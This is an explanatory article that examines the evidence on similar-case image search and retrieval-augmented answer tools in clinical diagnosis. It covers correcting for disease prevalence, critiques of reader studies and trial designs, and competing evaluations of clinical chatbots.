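The ten results include 8 of the archive's 1,000 A patients (0.8%) and 2 of its 1,000 B patients (0.2%). Among 10,000 patients at the clinic, 500 have A and 9,500 have B. If the same percentages apply, 4 of the A patients and 19 of the B patients have scans like this one. The chance that this patient has A is therefore 4 in 23, or about 17%.

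The general formula uses odds:

odds of A in the clinic = odds of A among the results × (overall odds of A in the clinic / overall odds of A in the archive)

Here the corrected odds are (8/2) × (5/95) / (50/50), or about 0.21. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is 0.21 / 1.21, or about 17%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent correction for programs that output a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) explains the method for more than two diseases, which is to multiply each disease's share by its frequency in the clinic, divide by its frequency in the archive, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. This doesn't work for a disease that is missing from the archive, because it would mean dividing by zero.

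The search was still informative, since it raised the probability of A from 5% to 17%. But B remains much more likely, even though A received 8 of the 10 votes.

Real collections differ at least this much in their share of cases with disease. Sotomayor, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval and Intelligent Interactive Visual Browser*, trained a chest CT search system on 1,252 image slices with COVID-19 and 1,230 without, a balance that few clinics would see. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 27 of 103 masses were malignant in a dataset from Emory University, 36 of 78 in one from Duke University and 447 of 449 in a third, iCAD. Almost any search of an archive like iCAD would return cancers.

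Developers seldom make the correction, although it requires only an estimate of local disease frequencies, for example from medical records. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) studied programs that classify images rather than retrieve them. Of 53 other papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned readjusting a program's probabilities. In their tests on 30 medical tasks, the probabilities generally became less reliable as disease frequencies moved away from those in the development data. Correcting the probabilities reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%, and still worked when the estimated frequencies were slightly off.

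### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that each disease looks the same in the archive and the clinic. In the example, this means that 0.8% of A patients in both places have scans like this one. Suppose the archive comes from a specialist hospital that sees A at an advanced stage, while the clinic sees it early. If only 0.2% of the clinic's A patients have such scans, the expected numbers are 1 patient with A and 19 with B. The probability of A is then 5%, the same as before the search. Castro and colleagues call this difference in appearance "manifestation shift" and say that nobody can correct for it without strong assumptions about how the appearance differs.

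Specialist hospitals also tend to receive patients both because of their diseases and because their scans are puzzling. The formula can handle selection by disease alone. When the scan's appearance also affects selection, the archive may contain links between appearance and disease that don't exist elsewhere, and correcting for them requires knowing how the patients were chosen.

Requiring a biopsy for every archived case makes the labels more reliable, but doctors mainly biopsy the lesions that worry them, so the archive no longer represents ordinary patients. Spada and colleagues' demand for confirmed diagnoses is reasonable, but meeting it could make counts drawn from the archive more misleading.

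Flores and colleagues add that the assumption suits diseases that cause what the image shows. It fits future events poorly, such as how long a patient will live, so the formula does not predict this patient's survival from that of ten similar patients.

### Ten results are a small sample

A share based on ten cases is also very uncertain. For 8 out of 10, a standard method (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94%. After the correction for disease frequency, the range is about 5% to 47%. At the bottom of this range, the radiologist has learned nothing from the search, and at the top, A and B are almost equally likely.

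Looking at more results reduces the role of chance but brings in worse matches. When Baldi and colleagues searched with melanomas that had an irregular pigment network, 76.6% of the first 5 results were relevant, but only 35.0% of the first 20. These percentages measure how many results matched a lesion already known to be a melanoma, whereas a clinician uses the results to judge whether a lesion is a melanoma. Baldi and colleagues warn that this measure, called precision, is not diagnostic accuracy.

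The interval also assumes ten independent patients, but the ten images may come from far fewer. According to *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a widely used brain tumour collection contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, about 13 per patient. If the eight A scans came from two patients and the two B scans from two others, the count by patient would be 2 to 2, and the corrected probability of A would fall back to 5%.

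Repeat images can also distort how common a diagnosis appears. Melanomas made up 0.5% of the lesions in Baldi and colleagues' archive but 1.2% of the images, because the archive held about three photographs of each melanoma and little more than one of each benign mole. A program can avoid both problems by showing only one image per patient and counting patients rather than images.

### Using cases without counting them

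Defenders of similar-case retrieval can reply that nobody has to tally the diagnoses of the retrieved cases. Baldi and colleagues say their system was not meant to give a single definitive diagnosis. In their view, similar-looking lesions with a different diagnosis are useful to the clinician, although they count as errors in a precision score. *Automated Dermoscopy Image Analysis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* describes a search system called FIDE in much the same way, as a digital atlas that the doctor browses while remaining responsible for the diagnosis.

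On this view, the two B scans may be the most valuable of the ten. A radiologist who had thought only of A now has a second disease to consider, and can compare the scans to see where the mesh is densest or whether the haze reaches the edge of the lung. The Berlin system's range of diagnoses suits this use well, as do Zhang and colleagues' searches on a single named finding.

This reply greatly weakens the frequency objection, because B belongs on the list of possibilities whether it makes up 20% or 60% of the results. But frequency still matters when the radiologist decides what to test for first. A 17% chance of A may justify a blood test but not a lung biopsy.

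Wrong labels do more damage in this use, because a radiologist comparing details may rely on a single mislabelled scan, whereas in a vote one mislabelled scan among ten shifts the result only a little. A search still cannot suggest a disease that the archive doesn't contain, and a radiologist may stop looking too early if the list seems complete.

Small samples and repeated images also limit how many diagnoses a search can add to the list. If a tenth of the similar patients in the archive have some third disease, ten independent results will include no case of it about 35% of the time. Ten images of two patients can suggest at most two diagnoses, unless a patient has more than one disease. Matches that reflect the hospital's scanner or stain are less dangerous here, because the clinician can see that the disease looks different, but they take up places that more useful cases could fill.

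## Whether seeing similar images improves diagnosis

Browsing similar cases for ideas, without counting them, helps patients only if it leads clinicians to better diagnoses. Researchers have been testing whether it does for more than twenty years. Aisen, Broderick and colleagues published one of the first reader studies in 2003, using a lung CT search system called ASSERT. According to Röhrich and colleagues, mainly less experienced readers benefited, and most of the early lung studies had significant weaknesses, such as having few test cases.

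Most studies since then have reported higher diagnostic accuracy with similar images, but the gains range from 2 to 55 percentage points, and the studies with the weakest designs reported the largest ones. The most careful study, from Berlin, found a gain of about 10 points, though that figure is uncertain.

### The Berlin study

Rumberger and colleagues recruited 36 radiologists for their study at Berlin's Charité hospital in March and April 2024. Of these, 28 had little or no experience of reading MRI scans of the orbit. Each radiologist diagnosed eight scans, four with the search tool and four without. The radiologists could use Google, Radiopaedia and StatDx (another radiology reference) throughout, so the study compared the tool with what radiologists already do.

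Half of the radiologists had the tool for the first four scans and half for the last four, so practice and tiredness should have affected both conditions about equally. Six radiologists read each of the 48 scans, three with the tool and three without, and nobody read the same scan twice. The specialist who scored the answers did not know which ones came from radiologists with the tool.

The radiologists got 91 of 144 readings right without the tool (63.19%) and 106 of 144 right with it (73.61%), a gain of 10.4 percentage points. If the tool had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large, called the p-value, would be 0.049. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the Berlin result only just qualifies, and a different score on one or two readings could have changed that. A simple calculation that treats the 288 readings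 as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the gain of about 0 to 21 percentage points.

The gains in the paper's abstract are much larger. Rumberger and colleagues calculated them by grouping the readings by the tools the radiologists chose to use. Accuracy was 55.88% with only ordinary references, 70.59% with only the search tool and 83.33% with both. The odds ratios were 2.07 for the search tool alone and 3.65 for both, compared with about 1.6 across all readings.

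However, the tool changed which scans the radiologists looked up. Without it, they looked nothing up in 43 of 144 readings, generally because they recognized the disease at once, and they got about 80% of these right. With the tool one click away, they looked nothing up in only 11 readings. About 32 readings, probably mostly easy ones, therefore moved from the group without a look-up to the group with one.

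Without the tool, the radiologists were right in about 56% of the 101 readings in which they looked something up. Adding 32 easier readings with an accuracy of 80% would raise that figure to about 62%, even if the tool contributed nothing. With the tool, the radiologists were right in about 73% of such readings, so it probably did help, but by less than the abstract suggests.

Rumberger and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. They excluded readings without a look-up from their comparison because the radiologists had skipped the references only when they were already confident. But this does not solve the problem when the tool changes how many readings are excluded.

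Radiologists used both kinds of reference in only 30 readings, and they spent longest on these, an average of 396 seconds. Some of the extra accuracy may come from the extra effort.

Reading times also depend on how the readings are grouped. According to the abstract, radiologists took 334 seconds with ordinary references and 236 seconds with the search tool alone. Across all readings, the average was 260 seconds without the tool and 257 with it. In the phase without the tool, readings with no look-up took about 80 seconds, so using the tool on quick cases like these lowered the search group's average. The tool didn't make radiologists faster, but it seems to have let them look up more cases in the same total time, which is useful.

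### Scans on which accuracy fell

With the tool, average accuracy rose on 21 of the 48 scans, stayed the same on 18 and fell on 9. On three of those nine, two of the three radiologists without the tool were right, compared with none of the three using it.

This is worrying, but it could partly be luck, because only three radiologists read each scan with the tool and three without it. Suppose a scan is so hard that radiologists have an even chance of getting it right, with or without the tool. The number who get it right would then fall from two without the tool to none with it about 5% of the time. If half of the 48 scans were that hard, luck would produce about one such fall. Three falls are more than that, but too few to show that the search misled anyone.

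The search may still have misled some radiologists. An old scan that closely resembles the patient's but shows a different disease could easily lead a radiologist to abandon a correct first impression. Rumberger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate whether confusing or irrelevant results had this effect. They also found no clear relationship between how well the search worked for a disease and how well the radiologists diagnosed it.

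Five of the authors may profit if the software is licensed commercially, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, preferably at several hospitals. Their financial interest does not justify dismissing the result, especially since the figures that weaken the abstract's claims come from the paper's own tables.

### The Vienna study

In Vienna, Röhrich and colleagues tested contextflow's prototype with eight radiologists, four of them residents (doctors still training in the specialty). They used 108 chest CTs, mostly from patients with diffuse lung disease, as in the running example of a scan with haze and mesh. Each radiologist read 27 scans without the tool and 27 others with it, and could use books and the internet in both cases.

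The abstract reports the 31.3% fall in reading time that contextflow advertises, and a rise in "overall diagnostic accuracy" from 34.7% to 42.2% that was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). But the paper's full results show that these accuracy percentages cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up. Across all readings, accuracy barely changed, from 44.9% (97 of 216 correct) to 46.7% (100 of 214).

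A shift in look-ups can produce such a gap even if nobody's diagnoses improve. Here is an invented example with 100 readings:

| Type of case | Readings | Correct | Looked up without the tool | Looked up with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 24 | No | No |
| Middling | 30 | 15 | No | Yes |
| Hard | 40 | 10 | Yes | Yes |

Radiologists get 49 of 100 cases right with or without the tool, even though accuracy rises both among the cases they look up and among those they don't. Without the tool, they look up only the hard cases and get 10 of 40 right (25%). With it, they also look up the moderately hard cases and get 25 of 70 right (36%). Among the cases they don't look up, accuracy rises from 39 of 60 (65%) to 24 of 30 (80%).

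The Vienna results follow the same pattern. The radiologists looked something up in 154 of 214 readings with the tool, compared with 95 of 216 without it. Accuracy rose in the readings with a look-up, and from 52.9% to 58.3% in those without one, but overall accuracy barely changed. Look-ups increased most among the four fully qualified radiologists, from 40 to 91. Their accuracy rose from 25.0% to 41.8% on the scans where they looked something up, but only from 41.7% to 44.9% on all scans.

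The tool may not account for all of the time saving, because the radiologists also became faster in readings without any look-up, where it can't have helped them. The average time for these readings fell from 186 to 115 seconds. The figure of 31.3% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the individual reader and for whether they looked anything up. The unadjusted average fell by 20%, from 279 to 222 seconds.

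One likely reason is that all eight radiologists read their first set of scans without the tool and their second set with it, 9 to 15 months later. The pandemic had delayed the second phase. By then they knew how the study worked and had more experience. The typical resident had reported on over 200 more chest CTs, and the typical qualified radiologist on over 300 more.

Röhrich and colleagues reply that residents and qualified radiologists had similar results, although the extra experience mattered proportionally less for the qualified group. This is a fair point about experience, but it doesn't rule out an effect from greater familiarity with the task. The study should have given half the radiologists the tool first, as the Berlin study did. Some authors were affiliated with contextflow.

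The prototype may also have helped too little with diagnosis. It labelled old cases by pattern, and a radiologist who already recognizes honeycombing may not learn much from seeing more examples. Röhrich and colleagues recommend adding verified diagnoses to the archive.

### Archives labelled with diagnoses

In a study from Seoul, *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis*, Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022) asked eight doctors to diagnose 80 chest CTs. Two weeks later the doctors read the same scans again, this time with the three most similar scans from an archive and the verified diagnosis for each. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%, and agreement between the readers rose from 0.32 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect. The system used Coreline Soft's algorithm for measuring lung texture, according to the company's *Deep learning based ILD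 diagnosis by chest CT*.

The 80 test patients came from the archive itself, which held 288 patients with only four diseases. An example from the radiology news site AuntMinnie shows why this matters. The patient had nonspecific interstitial pneumonia, a type of lung inflammation and scarring, and so did all three patients the search returned. Four readers got the case wrong the first time, with wrong answers that included smoking-related lung disease, but all four got it right with the search.

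Smoking-related disease was not one of the four diseases in the archive, so the search could never have returned an example of it. This protected readers in the study from a wrong diagnosis, but in a clinic it would steer radiologists away from the correct diagnosis when a patient does have smoking-related disease.

Spada and colleagues list a similar study in which nine readers classified scans for usual interstitial pneumonia, a pattern of lung scarring. The study used 100 test scans and data from 587 patients. Accuracy and agreement improved when the readers saw the three most similar scans and how each had been classified.

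There is also some evidence from pathology. When Wang and colleagues tested PathSearch with four pathologists, average accuracy rose from 68.0% to 86.0%, agreement between the pathologists from 0.33 to 0.63, and their confidence from 7.77 to 8.44. The gain in accuracy is large, but four readers are too few to show what pathologists in general would achieve.

### One product, three very different results

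Three groups tested the same product, Similar Patient Search from Siemens Healthineers. The user marks a region on a chest CT, and the program lists diseases with similar images. It also links each disease to reference text from the medical publisher Thieme, so these studies cannot separate the effect of the similar images from the effect of the text.

In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021) tested image retrieval software in Erlangen with three final-year medical students and three residents. The students' accuracy on 50 CTs was 18%, 28% and 44% without the software and 84%, 82% and 90% with it. The residents' accuracy rose from 56%, 56% and 70% to 94%, 90% and 96%. All three students were more accurate with the software than any of the residents were without it.

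There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Pogarell and colleagues chose the test cases from diseases that were in the product's archive. Participants read the same 50 scans again two months later. They got no feedback after the first round and saw the scans in a new order in the second, which limits the role of memory but doesn't remove it. They could also give up to three diagnoses per scan, and their answer counted as correct if any of the three was right. One author worked for Siemens.

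Accuracy was far lower in a study from Essen. In *AI co-pilot*, Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave five residents 50 CTs of complex lung diseases and also counted a case as correct if any of three diagnoses was right. The residents averaged 9.2 correct cases (18.4%) without the software and 16.8 (33.6%) with it three months later.

The Erlangen residents were more experienced than the Essen residents and read different cases. They also got a short history, including symptoms and smoking status, and could filter the results by features such as "chronic" or "infectious". The Essen residents knew only each patient's age and sex. Such differences in study design can make the same product appear to bring residents to near-perfect accuracy or to leave them wrong most of the time.

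The Essen residents had no reference sources in the first round. This exaggerates the benefit, because a resident who is stumped by a scan would normally look something up. Haubold and colleagues, some of whom worked for Siemens or Thieme, acknowledge that their study cannot show whether the software is better than a good textbook.

As a check for practice effects, three residents read the scans a third time, without the software, a year after the second round. Their scores did not increase significantly. They read the scans again later that day with the software and scored significantly higher. This counts against a steady improvement from repetition, although the scans were still fresh in their minds at the fourth reading.

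The third test of the product was much smaller. Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, studied two residents and 28 patients, divided into two sets of 14. In the abstract, accuracy rises from 35.7% without the software to 53.6% with it, but these percentages come from different patients. The first set may have been harder than the second, which the residents read only with the software available.

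The two residents' accuracy on the same 14 patients rose from 35.7% to 46.4%, or from 10 to 13 correct out of 28 readings. All three extra correct answers came from one resident, while the other got 5 of 14 right both times. Böttcher and colleagues conclude that the software improves accuracy, but a difference of three answers cannot support this.

### Similar images or a stated answer

Clinicians need more time to compare similar images than to read a diagnosis suggested by a program. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler compared these two types of help in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). Their 302 participants came from 41 countries, and just over half were dermatologists. On a website, they sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first on their own and then with one type of help.

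One neural network supplied three of the types of help: a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and similar images with known diagnoses. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% with the seven probabilities, but neither the single probability nor the similar images improved it. Participants took an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar images and 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities. They also enlarged fewer of the similar images as the test went on.

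The poor result for similar images may reflect the unusual display, which showed the four closest images from each of the seven diagnoses, 28 in all. In an ordinary search, five melanomas among six results are a strong hint of melanoma. Here every diagnosis always had four images, so the labels gave no hint, and participants had to judge the resemblance themselves from small pictures. Tschandl and colleagues accept that another form of image search might still help.

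In a later study in Zurich, one experienced dermatologist and eight residents each diagnosed 100 skin images (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023, *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*). A day later they diagnosed the same images again, rotated by 180 degrees, with the six most similar images shown beside each one. A coloured border showed the diagnosis of each retrieved image. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. The readers corrected 224 wrong answers and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones.

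But a program that simply chose the most common diagnosis among the six images was right 89.2% of the time, and seven of the nine readers were less accurate than that even with the tool. The readers may have improved mostly by following the most common diagnosis. They changed 20 right answers to wrong ones, and in 12 of those cases the new answer matched the most common diagnosis.

The mix of cases also helped. Nearly 80% of the test images showed ordinary moles, so calling every lesion a mole would have scored almost 80%, far above the readers' average without help. Their main mistake had been to suspect melanoma too often, and with the similar images, false alarms for melanoma fell from 171 to 81. Because the test images and the archive came from the same collection, the search results also showed the readers roughly how common moles were, which they might not learn in a clinic. Still,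 the readers did not just call everything a mole, since missed melanomas also fell, from 21 to 14 out of 64.

The two skin studies suggest that clinicians benefit more from the labels on similar images than from the images themselves. Neither study tested this directly, which would require giving one group the labelled images and another only a count of the labels. If both groups did equally well, the images would add nothing to accuracy, though they might still help clinicians notice when the majority label is wrong.

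A stated answer can mislead clinicians when it is wrong. When Tschandl and colleagues deliberately changed the AI's probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis, participants did worse than they had without help. The researchers didn't repeat this test with similar images, so we can't tell from their study which kind of help is safer when it is wrong.

### Why the reported gains differ so much

The results for lung and orbital scans form a rough pattern once they are side by side:

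| Study | Readers | Read the same cases twice | Could use references without the tool | Accuracy without and with the tool | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 radiologists | No | Yes | 44.9%, 46.7% | 2 |
| Rumberger and colleagues | 36 radiologists | No | Yes | 63.2%, 73.6% | 10 |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents | Yes | Yes | 35.7%, 46.4% | 11 |
| Choe and colleagues | 8 doctors | Yes | Yes | 46.1%, 60.9% | 15 |
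| Haubold and colleagues | 5 residents | Yes | No | 18.4%, 33.6% | 15 |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 residents | Yes | No | 60.7%, 93.3% | 33 |
| Pogarell and colleagues | 3 students | Yes | No | 30.0%, 85.3% | 55 |

The smallest gains come from the two studies in which radiologists could use their normal references and never read a case twice. The largest come from a study with neither safeguard. The studies also differ in their software, diseases and readers, so study design may not explain all of the difference in gains. But the lack of either safeguard would tend to inflate the gain, so a hospital deciding whether to buy such a tool should expect a gain closer to the smallest in the table.

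Repeating cases is a problem mainly because readers always saw them without the tool first. Even without feedback, a reader may have thought about a puzzling scan between readings or come across the disease elsewhere. Haubold and colleagues kept their residents away from lung patients between the first two rounds to reduce this risk, but reversing the order for half of the readers would have been simpler and more effective.

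The number of readers matters as much as the number of scans. The five Essen residents gained 13, 1, 7, 4 and 13 correct cases out of 50, so the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is about 1 to 14 cases. Adding hundreds of scans would not narrow it much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between residents. Recruiting 36 radiologists, as in Berlin, is a better use of the same effort, even if each reads only eight scans.

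### Who gains most

Beginners plausibly gain most from similar images, since they have seen the fewest cases. The Erlangen students gained more than the residents. In the skin study by Tschandl and colleagues, the least experienced participants also gained most, but from the stated probabilities rather than from similar images.

Other results show no clear trend with experience. In Berlin, residents' accuracy was 62.26% when they used only ordinary references and 79.49% when they used only the search tool. The corresponding figures were 59.09% and 53.13% for board-certified radiologists below senior rank, and 40.74% and 77.42% for senior radiologists. These figures are affected by the same shift in look-ups as the abstract's, and each is based on only 22 to 53 readings, so the differences between ranks may mean very little.

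Seniority is probably the wrong measure of who benefits from similar images. A radiologist with 20 years of experience may have seen very few tumours of the orbit, and similar images could help them as much as they help a resident. In the Berlin study, radiologists with no experience of orbital MRI improved from 52% to 77.27%, while those with sufficient experience improved from 56.25% to 66.67%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the inexperienced group improved more, as one would expect.

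Experience may also make the results easier to use. In the study by Böttcher and colleagues, an expert chest radiologist rated the search results as relevant to the diagnosis in 27 of 28 cases, while the two residents did so in only about half of the cases in which they used the software. Telling a meaningful resemblance from a superficial one requires knowing what to look for, which could limit how much beginners benefit from an image search outside a well-chosen set of test cases.

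### Tests in which the archive held the answer

In the Berlin, Erlangen and Seoul studies, the archive contained examples of every test patient's disease. Researchers need some such cases, because a search can only help if there is a relevant example to find. But a study that includes only such cases measures the benefit but not the main risk.

The only test of how residents perform when the archive lacks the correct answer was a partial one, using scans of healthy patients. The Siemens archive contains no normal scans, so for a healthy patient it can only return images of diseased lungs. Böttcher and colleagues included four normal scans, and the residents recognized all four as normal. This is only partly reassuring, because normal lungs are much easier to tell from diseased ones than one rare lung disease is from another.

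Suppose one patient in five has a disease that the archive lacks, as in the skin collection with 26 common conditions. If the Berlin gain of 10.4 points applies to the other four, and the tool doesn't change accuracy for the fifth, the overall gain is 8.3 points. If misleading matches lower accuracy by 20 points among patients with a missing disease, the overall gain falls to 4.3 points. The 20 points are a guess, since none of these studies measured that loss. Researchers could measure it quite easily by removing a few diseases from the archive before the test, without telling the readers which ones.

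## Whether answers drawn from retrieved documents improve decisions

An image search can suggest only the diseases in its archive, whereas a retrieval-augmented answer tool searches medical texts and can offer something on almost any disease. But the tool also interprets what it finds, which adds another source of error. In two randomized trials, these tools saved clinicians a lot of time, but neither trial showed that clinicians' decisions improved.

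### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose further tests show that the patient with the hazy, meshed scan has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The doctor asks an answer tool whether to start long-term steroids. Guidelines advise against this, but doctors often give steroids for hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an allergic lung disease that can look similar on a scan.

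Before a clinician asks a question, the developers split every guideline and article in the library into passages, typically of a few hundred words, because a single embedding for a 100-page guideline would blur its contents together. Neighbouring passages often overlap by a few sentences, so a cut is less likely to separate a statement from its context. A program then computes an embedding for each passage and stores it with a record of the passage's source.

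When the doctor sends the question, the tool embeds it and looks for the closest passages, much as an image search does with scans. This can work even if the guideline says "corticosteroids" and the doctor typed "prednisone". Many tools also run a keyword search, which is better at catching exact drug names and doses. They then have to merge the two rankings. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each passage as follows:

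score = 1/(60 + rank by embedding) + 1/(60 + rank by keyword)

A passage that comes fifth in both the keyword and embedding searches scores 0.031, while one that comes first by keyword but 40th by embedding scores 0.026. The tool therefore ranks the passage that did fairly well in both searches higher.

A second model often then re-ranks the top few dozen passages by processing each one together with the question. This is too slow for a whole library, but it can detect when a passage about steroids concerns the wrong lung disease.

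Finally, the tool gives the language model the question and the numbered top passages, and instructs it to answer from these passages and cite them. The model writes the answer, and the software turns the citation numbers into links. Some tools let the clinician see the evidence itself. In Scout, which searches patient records at Duke Health in North Carolina, clicking a citation opens a card with the note or measurement behind the claim, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026).

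### Where the process breaks down

The search may miss the right source. The library might lack the current guideline, or the doctor might type "lung fibrosis" and leave out "idiopathic". Splitting documents into passages can also separate the words "start with prednisone" from a heading that limits the advice to hypersensitivity pneumonitis. The tool still retrieves its usual number of passages, and the model writes an answer from them unless the developers have set it up to decline.

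Even when the system retrieves the right passage, the model can misinterpret it, for example by skipping an exception or applying an adult dose to a child. It may also fill a gap with information from its training, which the reader cannot easily tell apart from the retrieved material.

A citation can be real and on the right subject but still fail to support the sentence it follows. For example, a claim about survival might link to a trial that measured only lung function. This is harder to notice than an invented reference because the link works. Small error rates also add up over a long answer. If 97% of citations support their sentences and the errors are independent, an answer with ten citations has about a 26% chance of containing at least one that doesn't.

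An answer can also be accurate and well cited but incomplete, and a doctor who checks every link could still miss the omission. For example, the tool might correctly advise against steroids but leave out the drugs that slow this kind of scarring.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that ten language models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on guideline knowledge, but only 0.182 to 0.447 on realistic scenarios involving laboratory results. In those scenarios, the models were fairly good at identifying the relevant clinical information (0.770 on average) but poor at matching it to evidence (0.165) or making recommendations (0.160). The benchmark's 1,536 physician-written test items link each medical claim in the scoring criteria to a specific piece of source text. The materials were in Chinese, and the researchers tested language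 models rather than finished clinical products. But the result suggests that giving a model the right guideline does not ensure that the model will apply it correctly to a patient.

### The ALLIANCE trial

ALLIANCE was a randomized trial of Prof. Valmed, a retrieval-augmented answer tool. The tool has had a CE mark since March 2025, which allows it to be sold in the EU for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues recruited 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway. Only about a quarter were specialists in rheumatology, which covers diseases of the joints and many immune disorders.

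Half of the physicians used Prof. Valmed. The others could use the reference work UpToDate or anything else except language models, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah. This makes the comparison fair, as in the Berlin study.

Each physician diagnosed three patients from published case reports. The patients had Cogan syndrome, which inflames the eyes and inner ears; dermatomyositis, which affects the skin and muscles; and familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease with recurring fevers. The Cogan patient, for example, was a 61-year-old man with ringing in the ears, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes. Physicians could list up to three diagnoses and had to give a probability for each.

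| Measure | Physicians with Prof. Valmed | Physicians with ordinary resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Any of three choices correct | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | – |

The tool more than halved the time per case but did not improve the first diagnosis. The 10-point difference in the second row was not statistically significant (p = 0.291). It may still be real, because a tool that suggests several diseases could well broaden a physician's list more than it improves the first choice.

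The physicians in that group were right 22% of the time before they used Prof. Valmed, so looking something up seems to have helped. But the tool helped no more than ordinary references did.

Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so the gap widened from about 17 to 24 percentage points. Knitza and colleagues also found overconfidence in the control group, so the tool did not create the problem. But a physician who is too sure of a wrong diagnosis may not order the test that would correct it, and that harm would outweigh the benefit of the time saved.

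In an exploratory analysis, Knitza and colleagues also found substantial over-reliance on the tool and little under-reliance. This fits the first row of the table, where physicians using the tool had the same average score as the tool alone. The matching averages do not prove that physicians copied the tool's answers, since they could have been right on different cases. Physicians also had about twice as many chances to over-rely on the tool by following bad advice as to under-rely on it by rejecting good advice, because its first choice was wrong about two-thirds of the time.

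About two-thirds of participants still called the tool trustworthy and over 80% said they would use it again, but only 36% found mistakes easy to fix when using it.

Three cases are too few to show how the tool performs across rheumatology, and it might have done better on a different three. The number of answers was also modest, as the published percentages fit groups of 42 and 40 physicians, or 126 and 120 answers. If these answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in first-choice accuracy would run from about 14 percentage points worse with the tool to 10 points better. The true uncertainty is larger because each physician gave three answers and everyone saw the same cases.

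A randomized trial by an overlapping team was more encouraging. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, found that students diagnosed more accurately with a language model. This may be because beginners have more to gain, as with similar images.

### General models against clinical tools

ALLIANCE compared an answer tool with ordinary references, but many clinicians now choose between a specialized tool and a general chatbot. A study published in Nature Medicine in June 2026 concluded that the general models were better.

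Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's Expert AI. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the clinical tools did worse on all three sets of questions: 500 multiple-choice questions on medical knowledge, 500 from HealthBench (a collection of health conversations released by OpenAI) and 100 that NYU physicians had asked their hospital's internal version of GPT. On the NYU questions, OpenEvidence only tied with the AI-generated answers in Google's search results.

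The 100 questions from NYU are the most informative part. Twelve physicians, three per answer, judged the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written them (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). These questions were unpublished, so the general models could not have learned the answers in training, although they may have done so for the other two sets.

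OpenEvidence called for a retraction, objecting to the published test questions and alleging a conflict of interest. It said the NYU group had asked for access to its software to build a competing product. Oermann replied that the authors stood by their results and had disclosed their relevant interests. UpToDate criticized the small sample and the lack of a rigorous standard for a correct answer. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that the ranking would favour general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

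Ghassemi's point applies to the NYU set because a reviewer can easily mistake a well-written answer for a more correct one. The criticism about published questions is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to that set.

According to Palmer, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison three days after the study appeared. The resulting paper, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reported results in the opposite direction. 149 US physicians, each working in their own specialty, compared pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence users without knowing which system had written each answer. The general models were newer (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro), and all of them could search the web.

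Feng and colleagues measured each system's "win difference", the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, lost in 14.7% and tied in the rest, a win difference of about 30 points. Its win difference on accuracy against all three general models together was 24.7 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8). Claude's and Gemini's win differences were close to zero, and GPT-5.5's was −21.1.

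OpenEvidence supplied the questions, emailed the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers analysed the data independently. OpenEvidence contacted 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. The advantage remained among physicians without an account, but was smaller.

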